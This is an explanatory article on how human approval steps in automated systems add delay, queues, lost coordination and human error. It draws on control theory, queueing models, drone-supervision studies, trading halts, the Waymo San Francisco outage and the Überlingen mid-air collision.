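# The costs of human-in-the-loop control: delay, lost coordination and human error in supervised automation

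## What is human-in-the-loop control, and how can it make a system worse?

In human-in-the-loop control, an automated system cannot act without a person's approval or action. When a car navigation program finds a quicker route, for example, it shows it on the screen but keeps the old route until the driver taps to accept the new one. That tap is an approval step, a point at which an automated system must wait for a person to accept, change or reject its proposed action. Hospitals, banks and police forces use approval steps for decisions in which a mistake could do serious harm.

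The approval step is there so that the driver can refuse the quicker road if they know it floods. But a driver who answers after the turning has gone by, or rejects a good route out of habit, arrives later than if the program had changed the route without asking. A driver who taps without looking gains nothing from being asked. An approval step can therefore make a whole system worse by separating machines that engineers built to act together and at speed, and by adding the approver's mistakes.

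### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in "human-in-the-loop" is a control loop, in which a machine measures something, decides what to do, acts, and measures again. Control is closed-loop when the machine repeats this cycle without waiting for a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) sorts systems by the person's role in that cycle. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. This suits separate, widely spaced decisions, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches, gives guidance and can stop it. This makes more sense where a person may decide too slowly. With the human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance.

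Other writers define "in the loop" differently. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, count a person as in the loop who influences most or all of a system's decisions throughout its operation, which someone could do without approving any individual action. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase has become too vague to reassure anybody. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means giving them information, normally without expecting them to act on it, whereas in a control loop the person's decision changes what the machine does. A supplier can therefore promise control and deliver only information. The strict sense avoids this by counting a person as in the loop only if the system cannot act without that person.

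Even in the strict sense, the person may contribute very little. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a construction from the theory of computation to model the machine as a program that pauses at certain points for a human to answer a question. They call a question "real" only if the program could produce different outputs depending on the answer, and stopping the program does not count as an output. A plain yes-or-no approval involves no real questions, because for any given input the machine produces either one fixed result or nothing. The approver can therefore prevent a bad action but cannot supply a better one.

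Chiodo and colleagues also use route planning as an example. A driver who can only take or ignore one suggested route is doing what they call trivial monitoring, while a driver who picks from several routes finishes the computation. If the program asks when the driver must arrive and who else is coming, and may end up suggesting the train, the driver shapes the result throughout. They favour this last kind of involvement for safety, but note that each real question adds a branch to the computation and makes the whole system's behaviour harder to predict.

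### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for grading these arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance. When signals take time to travel, an operator who steers every movement tends to correct too late and too much. Engineers therefore gave the quick measuring and correcting to a computer beside the arm and left the operator to set tasks and step in.

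An experimental robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows how an operator and a machine can divide a task. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator taught it the positions, then pressed one button to start. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the resistance exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again.

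Sheridan and Verplank's scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that need not even report.

| Level | Division of work | Person's part | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | Decides | In the loop |
| 2 | The computer sets out the options | Decides | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer sets out options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | Decides | In the loop |
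| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Acts or declines | In the loop |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | **Approval** | In the loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | **Veto** | On the loop |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | **Notification** | On or out of the loop |
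| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | **Notification** on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it judges that the person should know | **Notification** at the computer's discretion | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | None | Out of the loop |

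Level 7 is a borderline case because the notice arrives too late to stop the event, though it may let a person stop the next one.

If the approver is busy, asleep or out of the room, a level 5 system halts, while a level 6 system proceeds. A designer choosing between them must decide which failure to risk, and the sensible choice depends on whether doing nothing is safe. Delay is usually safe for a payment but not for an aircraft on a collision course.

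A system's level of autonomy in practice may also differ from its level on paper. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which concerns AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings or the company's policy state. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar drift in software security, where people first approve each action, then watch a stream of actions, and finally just read a summary. This happens partly because people stop checking a system that is usually right, and partly because an approval step slows down a program that can repair a flaw in seconds, so somebody eventually removes the step. This argument rests on known mechanisms and incentives, and leaves open how often or how fast the drift happens.

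### Approving, monitoring and taking over

In ordinary speech, "human oversight" can mean approving each action, watching a machine run, or taking the controls after a failure. These jobs require different abilities, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

An approver judges one proposal at a time, and this can be tested fairly directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists the time that approvals take, the share of proposals that reviewers edit or reject, and a trial in which testers slip in materially wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. The testers block the action before it has any effect.

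A monitor, by contrast, watches a machine that runs whether or not anyone is looking. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants, first described this problem in full in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). By an irony she meant a solution that makes a problem worse instead of reducing it, according to *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024). Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but they then leave the operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate and to watch the rest. Yet even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms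 are therefore needed to alert the operator, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarms fail.

Taking over is harder still. Skills fade without use, so a once expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and it needs better handling than usual. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over at once has no time to do this. Researchers now call this kind of slow or poor takeover the out-of-the-loop problem. Tests of takeover have little in common with tests of approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover and to reach competent control, and what happens during the delay. For failures that unfold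 within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Having to approve every step only partly keeps a person's attention on the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on accounts by programmers who supervise coding agents. They describe the work as stultifying, with outputs to babysit and the occasional error to catch. They grow distant from the code they must review, but still have to be ready for the moment that needs real thought. Self-reports can't show how common this is, but they suggest that frequent approval can come to resemble monitoring.

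### Why approval is the usual safeguard

Machines make mistakes, and an approval step gives a person the chance to catch them before they cause harm. If a drug pump makes a mistake, a later review may explain what went wrong, but the patient has already received the drug.

People also have information that the machine lacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of child-welfare workers who used a computer-generated score when deciding which referrals to take up. The system was miscalculating some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare. The workers could see the correct records and were free to depart from the score, so they could allow for the error. After the tool came into use, a larger share of the referrals they took up led to services for the family. This before-and-after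 comparison does not show how the score would have done alone, but the episode shows that a useful approver needs a source of information other than the machine and permission to act on it.

Human control also gives someone responsibility for the result, which is partly why laws in several fields require a human decision. Bainbridge expected people to remain in high-risk systems because the public would not accept such systems without them. But the person responsible may take the blame while a faulty system stays in service, a role that Chiodo and colleagues, citing Elish, call a "moral crumple zone".

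In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that cooperation between people and AI agents is important where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing. But they call a human in the loop "often impractical". Some decisions come too quickly, as in a chat application with millions of users. (The number of replies is surely as much of a problem as their speed, since one reply could wait for a reviewer but no company could hire enough reviewers for all of them.) In other cases, human bias and error compound the machine's errors and increase the risk. They add that people in the loop tend to trust the system too much.

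### Lost coupling and added error

Coupling is how directly and quickly one part of a system responds to another. Suppose an accident closes a motorway, and a navigation service divides a thousand cars between two side roads, adjusting the shares as it monitors the traffic. The cars and the service are closely coupled. If each driver has to approve each change, some will accept at once, some after five minutes and some never. By then the traffic will have changed, and the plan will no longer fit it. Even if every driver decides sensibly, one road may be jammed while the other is half empty.

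Uncoupling is the loss of direct, timely response between automated parts when a designer places a person between them. Someone who examines decisions one at a time can miss it, because the harm lies in how the decisions fit together. The harm is greater when conditions change during the pause or when other machines depend on the action. If the arm at MIT had needed permission for every half-turn, the job would have been tedious, but the nut would have stayed where it was.

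Close coupling between machines also has dangers. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock-market collapse. Trading algorithms contributed to it by reacting to one another, although each was working as intended. A person who causes a pause between such machines may do some good even if they judge nothing correctly.

Human error can also make a system worse. An approver may let a wrong proposal through because of automation bias (following the machine's advice instead of checking other available evidence) or complacency (monitoring the machine less than its risk of failure warrants). The outcome is then as bad as it would have been without approval, but it comes later, and colleagues may have relaxed their own checks because they believed somebody had looked. An approver may also replace a right proposal with a wrong one, which adds an error the machine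 would not have made. Suppose a machine gets 2 proposals in 100 wrong. An approver who corrects one of those two but spoils three of the 98 good ones raises the number of errors from two to four.

Bainbridge argued that if engineers can fully specify a decision, nobody can verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it can decide faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. She called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The argument is strongest where the rules cover everything that matters. The child-welfare workers could do more than judge whether a score seemed acceptable, because their records held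 facts that were wrong in the score.

Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer make decisions using methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way to run the process. But slowing a machine to the pace of its checker can disrupt its coordination with the machines around it. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

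## How does waiting for approval uncouple automated systems?

An approval step uncouples machines mainly by adding delay. While a request waits, the measurements it was based on go out of date, other requests queue behind it, and machines whose actions depended on it may already have moved. The size of each effect can be estimated with fairly simple arithmetic.

### Delay in a control loop

Suppose a machine keeps the water in a tank at a set level. The water is 10 cm too high, and every minute the machine measures the excess and drains half of it. The excess falls to 5 cm, then 2.5, then 1.25.

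Now suppose that each correction needs an operator's approval, which takes three minutes. The machine measures an excess of 10 cm four times before the first correction takes effect, so it proposes draining 5 cm four times. The operator approves all four, and the water drops to 10 cm below the target. One more correction is still on its way, and it lowers the water to 12.5 cm below the target. The refilling is also based on readings that are three minutes old, so the water then climbs to 15 cm above the target and keeps swinging more and more widely. Yet every reading was accurate, and every approval was reasonable given the reading. An operator who kept track of the corrections already on their way could withhold some approvals, but this extra work is necessary only because of the delay.

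Engineers use two quantities, the crossover frequency and the phase margin, to work out how much delay a loop can take before this happens. The error can be treated as a wave that rises and falls. A correction normally pushes against the error, but if it arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the same way and makes the error bigger. The crossover frequency is the rate of oscillation at which each correction is the same size as the error that prompted it. In most loops, faster oscillations produce weaker corrections and die out. The phase margin is how much further the corrections could lag at the crossover frequency before they were half a cycle late. The teaching text *Stability margins* describes it as the lag an engineer can add before the loop reaches the boundary of stability. Engineers measure it as an angle, with 360 degrees, or about 6.28 radians, for a full cycle.

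A fixed delay leaves the size of a correction alone but makes it late, and the same delay takes up a larger part of a fast cycle than of a slow one. *Delay and delay margin*, from the same course, derives this formula:

tolerable delay (seconds) = phase margin (radians) ÷ crossover frequency (radians per second)

A loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second can tolerate a delay of up to about 1.05 seconds. If a person in the loop needs 5 seconds to respond, the loop becomes unstable. With the same phase margin, it could tolerate a 5-second delay only if its crossover frequency were lowered to about 0.21 radians per second, which would make it about five times slower. Even then it would be on the edge of instability, so a careful engineer would slow it down further. The slower loop would also take longer to correct disturbances.

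The more strongly a machine corrects errors, the less delay it can tolerate before becoming unstable. In one exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, a control loop can tolerate 3.49 seconds of delay, but making its corrections ten times as strong cuts this to about 0.3 seconds. In another, the corrections are always smaller than the errors, so no amount of delay makes the loop unstable. Waiting for approval could do little to destabilize such a system, though its corrections would still arrive late.

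The formula applies to a constant delay in a loop that responds in proportion to the error. A person may answer in one second, in thirty or not at all, so the formula gives only a rough idea of scale. It can still help designers decide where to put the person. If an operator approves the tank's target level and the machine handles the draining, a three-minute wait before the target changes will rarely matter. Designers of insulin pumps face a similar choice, since a patient may be asleep when the dose needs changing.

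### Queues for one reviewer

When one person reviews requests from many machines, the requests also have to wait for one another. Suppose a reviewer averages a minute per request, and so can handle 60 an hour. If 50 an hour arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a minute, none would wait. But real requests come in bunches, and the reviewer cannot save idle minutes for the next rush.

In the simplest model in queueing theory, requests arrive at random, review times also vary at random, and one reviewer takes the requests in order. The average time between a request and its answer is then:

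average time = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

At 50 requests an hour, approval takes an average of 6 minutes, of which the review itself takes only one. At 58 requests an hour, approval takes an average of 30 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number of unanswered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 70% | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 |
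| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes | 29 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 |

When more than 60 requests arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 70 an hour it grows by about 10 an hour, so a three-hour surge leaves about 30 requests waiting. If arrivals then drop back to 50 an hour, the reviewer needs another three hours to clear the backlog. Reviewers need idle time to keep answers quick, even though a manager trying to save money will want them busy nearly all the time.

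The model treats each request as independent of the others, an assumption that can fail badly in an emergency. On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's driverless taxis froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog caused delays that added to the congestion.

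These workers give advice that the car's software can reject, so this is not strictly human-in-the-loop control. But a car waiting for advice blocks the road just as a car waiting for permission does. In February 2026, Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reported that Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be enough when only a few cars meet blocked lanes. But if a tenth of the fleet asked for help at once, those 70 or so workers would have 300 requests to handle.

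### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines that one person can run, which they call the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (its neglect time) and how long a person must then spend on it (the interaction time):

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

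If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can run ten of them. An approval step reduces the time each robot can work alone, because the robot has to stop whenever it needs permission. If the robot must ask after every minute of work and each approval takes 30 seconds, one person can run only three.

A team of robots can have a high fan-out without getting much work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can increase a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember.

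The formula also leaves out waiting, as if each robot needed help only when the operator had just finished with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct for this by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robots in the first example wait an average of two minutes for the operator, the fan-out falls from ten to four.

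Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Each used one of four versions of the software, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. For the busier session, including the measured waits in the formula reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The reduction was 36% even for the version that needed no approval to fire, because the operator still had to notice when a route needed changing.

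Queues caused little of this waiting. Drones waited 35 seconds on average while the operator dealt with another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed help. A request for approval alerts the operator that a machine is waiting, which should shorten the second kind of delay. But prompts can distract people. One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and participants became so absorbed in fixing the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, and Cummings and Mitchell advise caution in applying them to other tasks.

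### Actions that have to match

Delay and queues would matter even if every machine worked alone. When machines choose actions that fit together, it also matters whether their approvals arrive at the same time.

Suppose a power line is overloaded. A control program proposes cutting the output of a power station at one end by 100 megawatts and raising the output of a station at the other end by the same amount. If both changes happen at once, the line carries less and supply still matches demand. But if one operator approves the cut immediately and another considers the increase for five minutes, the network runs 100 megawatts short for those five minutes. Neither operator has been careless, and the second may even have a good reason to refuse if they can see only their own station and it seems to be running well.

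The more approvals a joint plan needs, the less likely it is to happen as intended. If ten operators each approve in time 95% of the time, independently, all ten do so only 60% of the time. With twenty operators, the figure is 36%. A late approval matters more when the machines' actions depend on one another. If one of ten robots cleaning separate rooms has to wait, the other nine rooms still get cleaned, but if one of ten robots lifting a beam has to wait, the rest may drop it. Aircraft collision avoidance also depends on coordinated actions, since one pilot may need to climb while the other descends.

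The San Francisco power failure caused this kind of problem as well as a queue. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, or several together, which is hard if remote workers treat each car as a separate case. A worker could correctly tell one car to proceed, but it would stay stuck if the car in front was still waiting for its own answer.

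One remedy is to have a single person approve the whole plan, so that its parts happen together or not at all. But this gives the approver more to judge, and the plan may be out of date by the time they finish. Programmers face a similar choice when a backlog of code reviews holds up several changes that depend on one another.

### When slack protects

Close links between machines can also spread trouble, as they did in the Flash Crash. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) calls a system tightly coupled when its processes "cannot wait or stand by until attended to". Its steps follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Many chemical plants are like this. A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls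 ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can do another course first.

Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned. Several small failures combine, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before anyone understands it. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow recounts how four failures that the operators could easily have handled one at a time coincided at Three Mile Island. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. An approver is supposed to provide this kind of fresh look, but it takes time, and in many systems two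 hours would be far too long.

Perrow therefore sees a dilemma over who should make decisions. Tightly coupled processes move fast and in a fixed order, so they need central control and an immediate response. But when failures combine unexpectedly, decisions should fall to people close to the equipment, who have the best chance of working out what is happening. Perrow doubts that one system can combine central control with local decision-making, and found no clear solution short of redesigning the system and losing some efficiency.

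*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about the chances of managing such systems. One of Perrow's own examples partly supports this criticism. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed rules that keep aircraft a set distance apart and in narrow lanes. With the extra space, one late aircraft need not endanger the next. This slack is built into the airspace in advance, so nobody has to create it by pausing to think.

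A pause can also limit the damage from a machine that has gone wrong. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares weapons that need approval for each attack with weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The damage a faulty weapon could do depends on its task, its surroundings, and how much time passes before a person can correct it. If the weapon needs approval for each attack, a person can intervene before the next one. Otherwise, it might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might have the same fault. Similarly, a program that makes a wrong payment every ten seconds will make 60 of them if nobody notices for ten minutes. An approval step could stop the first, provided that the approver recognises it as wrong.

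### Do trading halts work?

Stock exchanges build pauses into a system that normally runs very fast. US regulators introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, only one market-wide halt occurred before the Covid-19 pandemic, on 27 October 1997. Four more occurred in March 2020. Each of these came after a 7% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and stopped trading on every US stock exchange for 15 minutes.

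Researchers disagree about how much these halts helped. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which uses detailed records of trades and quotes, finds that after trading resumed, share prices generally steadied, trading became cheaper and the pressure to sell eased. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that immediately after reopening, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But it also finds that trading volume rose, with more buying of the shares that had fallen most, and concludes that on balance the halts helped. The two studies may be measuring different periods, since prices can be volatile for the first few minutes after reopening and steadier later.

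A halt could also make a panic worse if traders rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. *Circuit breakers and market quality* finds that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, though a fast-falling market might do this without a halt too. It also quotes the New York Stock Exchange's report that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% mark for most of the rest of the day. On the fourth, 16 March, the market later fell almost twice as far.

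Nobody can know how the market would have moved on those days without the halts, and four halts in one month of one crisis are a small sample. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* reports that academic studies generally consider halts prudent but offer little evidence that they reduce later volatility or panic selling. The case for halts therefore rests only partly on measured results, and partly on the reasonable idea that people need time to find out what is happening.

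A trading halt avoids some of the problems of an approval step. A fixed rule triggers it, so it doesn't have to wait for a reviewer, and it stops all traders at once, so none has to wait while others carry on. An approval step inside one bank's trading program would stop only that program, while the prices it was responding to kept moving. Restarting is less coordinated, even among exchanges. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds significant differences between exchanges in when trading resumed after a halt.

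### Whether the process can wait

Slack protects a system only if the process can safely wait. The same condition determines whether to use an approval or a veto. Aircraft on a collision course cannot wait. Share trading can usually stop for 15 minutes, although shareholders may lose money if the price drops.

The safety of waiting can also depend on how many machines wait at once. One driverless car that waits a minute at a junction delays the people behind it, but a hundred waiting at the same time can block traffic across a district. Someone who tests an approval step on one machine on an ordinary day may therefore wrongly conclude that waiting is safe. A better test covers the worst hour, when many machines need an answer to the same question and the people who could give it are already busy.

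Designers can sometimes make waiting safer by giving the machine somewhere to wait. The drones in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation could circle at a chosen point. During the San Francisco power failure, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. The company then began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. With that information, a car should need to send fewer requests about dark signals, and if it has already parked, it can wait for an answer without blocking the junction.

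## What happens when a pilot must carry out a collision-avoidance system's instruction?

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the last defence against a mid-air collision, works out how two aircraft should move apart. On most airliners a pilot then has to make the move, although there is no time to wait for someone to review the instruction.

### How two TCAS units agree

TCAS uses radio signals to track nearby aircraft and estimate when they will be closest. It first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prepares the pilots to act. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed, but never to turn.

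When both aircraft need an RA, their TCAS units must choose opposite directions. The first unit to choose a climb sends the other a message that rules out climbing, so the other chooses a descent. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the unit with the higher identification number changes its choice. The units coordinate by data link, without any pilot or controller taking part.

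The pilots then have to carry out the resolution advisory (RA). This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The pilot approves an RA by flying it, so there is no separate approval button. The standard model of a pilot's response allows five seconds to react (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*). An aircraft in level flight then needs about three more seconds to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

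TCAS reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen or reverse an RA if the other aircraft's movements make it ineffective. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate closely until they instruct the pilots. After that, each RA works as intended only if the other aircraft's pilot cooperates. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022), from the European air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, warns that poor responses to RAs would seriously reduce the safety benefit of TCAS.

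### The Überlingen collision

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, uses cockpit recordings, TCAS data and radar to reconstruct two flights on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. One controller in Zurich was handling both. He allowed the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet, and 21 seconds after it got there, the Tupolev's crew called him from the same altitude.

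About two and a half minutes before the collision, the Tupolev's crew began discussing an aircraft that their TCAS display showed approaching from the left. They were still trying to locate it when the Boeing's copilot handed over the controls and went to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. Twelve seconds later, both crews heard a traffic advisory.

| Seconds before impact | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Zurich controller |
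|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | The pilot pushes the nose down as TCAS sounds "climb, climb" | |
| 34 | The captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend | | |
| 30 | | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
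| 29 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 27 | | The pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 13 | The crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Three seconds after the RA, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot had no official role on this flight and was sitting behind the pilot at the controls. He asked, "descend?", but the controller's second order interrupted the discussion, and the instructor acknowledged it immediately. The controller also said the other traffic was to the right, while the copilot pointed out an aircraft on the left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

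Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when they collided, so it would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

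The order of events made the conflict hard to resolve. The controller began speaking seven seconds before the RAs, so the Tupolev's crew had already started one manoeuvre when TCAS instructed them to do the opposite. The controller then repeated his order before the Boeing's crew had told him they were descending. TCAS could reverse an RA if the other aircraft moved the wrong way, but the version then in use sometimes failed to do so when necessary. Engineers corrected this in a later version.

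### What caused the accident

The first immediate cause BFU listed was that the air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late. By the time he ordered the descent, he could no longer ensure the required distance between the aircraft. The second was that the Tupolev's crew flew against their resolution advisory (RA).

The first systemic cause BFU listed was that the international regulations on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The crew therefore had to choose between the controller's instruction and TCAS's without a clear rule about which took priority. BFU lists TCAS training for everyone in the cockpit except the flight engineer, but none of them had flown the realistic simulator flights that the Boeing's pilots did regularly.

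The other systemic causes concerned staffing in Zurich, where managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) describes how the remaining controller took on the planning, radar and supervisor's roles. Technicians were upgrading the system that processed flight plans, and the paper strips that partly replaced it did not show the potential conflict. Johnson argues that BFU paid too little attention to how managers should assess the risks of such work beforehand. He also found that the Swiss authorities had missed opportunities to learn from two similar earlier near misses.

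Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow an RA even if a controller tells them otherwise. It later recommended sending RAs to controllers' screens and giving crews more practice in simulators. Always putting the RA first spares pilots a decision that the Tupolev's crew had to make in a few seconds. Pilots remain in the loop but have little to judge, and their main task is now to carry out the instruction promptly and accurately.

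### How often do pilots fly RAs correctly?

To find out how well pilots follow resolution advisories (RAs), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL analysed a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. In 84% of the encounters that produced an RA, only one of the two aircraft received one, so most encounters depended on a single crew's response. The study examined 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond.

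It scored the responses in two ways. Method A, the stricter one, compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the RA requires. Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react, accounts for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed, and checks whether the pilot has made enough progress. Both methods also score the RAs that were still in force after 12 seconds.

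| Response | Strict method, 8 seconds | Lenient method, 8 seconds | Strict method, 12 seconds | Lenient method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As required | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 17% | 28% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% | No separate category | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 11% | 11% |

The methods differ most on how many pilots flew in the opposite direction, with 34% under the strict method and 1% under the lenient one. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. The pilot takes five seconds to react and then reduces the climb at the expected rate. Three seconds later, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The strict method can score this as a response in the opposite direction because the aircraft is still going up. The lenient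 method scores it as correct because the pilot's response so far matches the standard model. It records an opposite response only if the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

The scores also cover slightly different sets of RAs. The strict method's totals cover 1,032 and exclude another 144 that only limited vertical speed, because radar data could not show whether pilots had followed them. The lenient method's overall totals at eight seconds cover 894, but a separate breakdown by the same method covers 1,029 and gives the same rates, 55% correct and 1% opposite. The difference in scoring, rather than in the sample, must therefore explain most of the gap.

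Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the opposite responses to level-off RAs were late ones, so the 34% figure does not mean that a third of pilots steer towards danger. In one example, the aircraft levelled off more than 20 seconds after the RA and still passed 952 feet from the other. But slow responses matter too, and even by the lenient method, only about half of RAs were flown as required. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, suggests that data recorded on board may be needed to decide which method is better. *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA* reports that airlines' guidance for assessing crews now includes two scoring methods.

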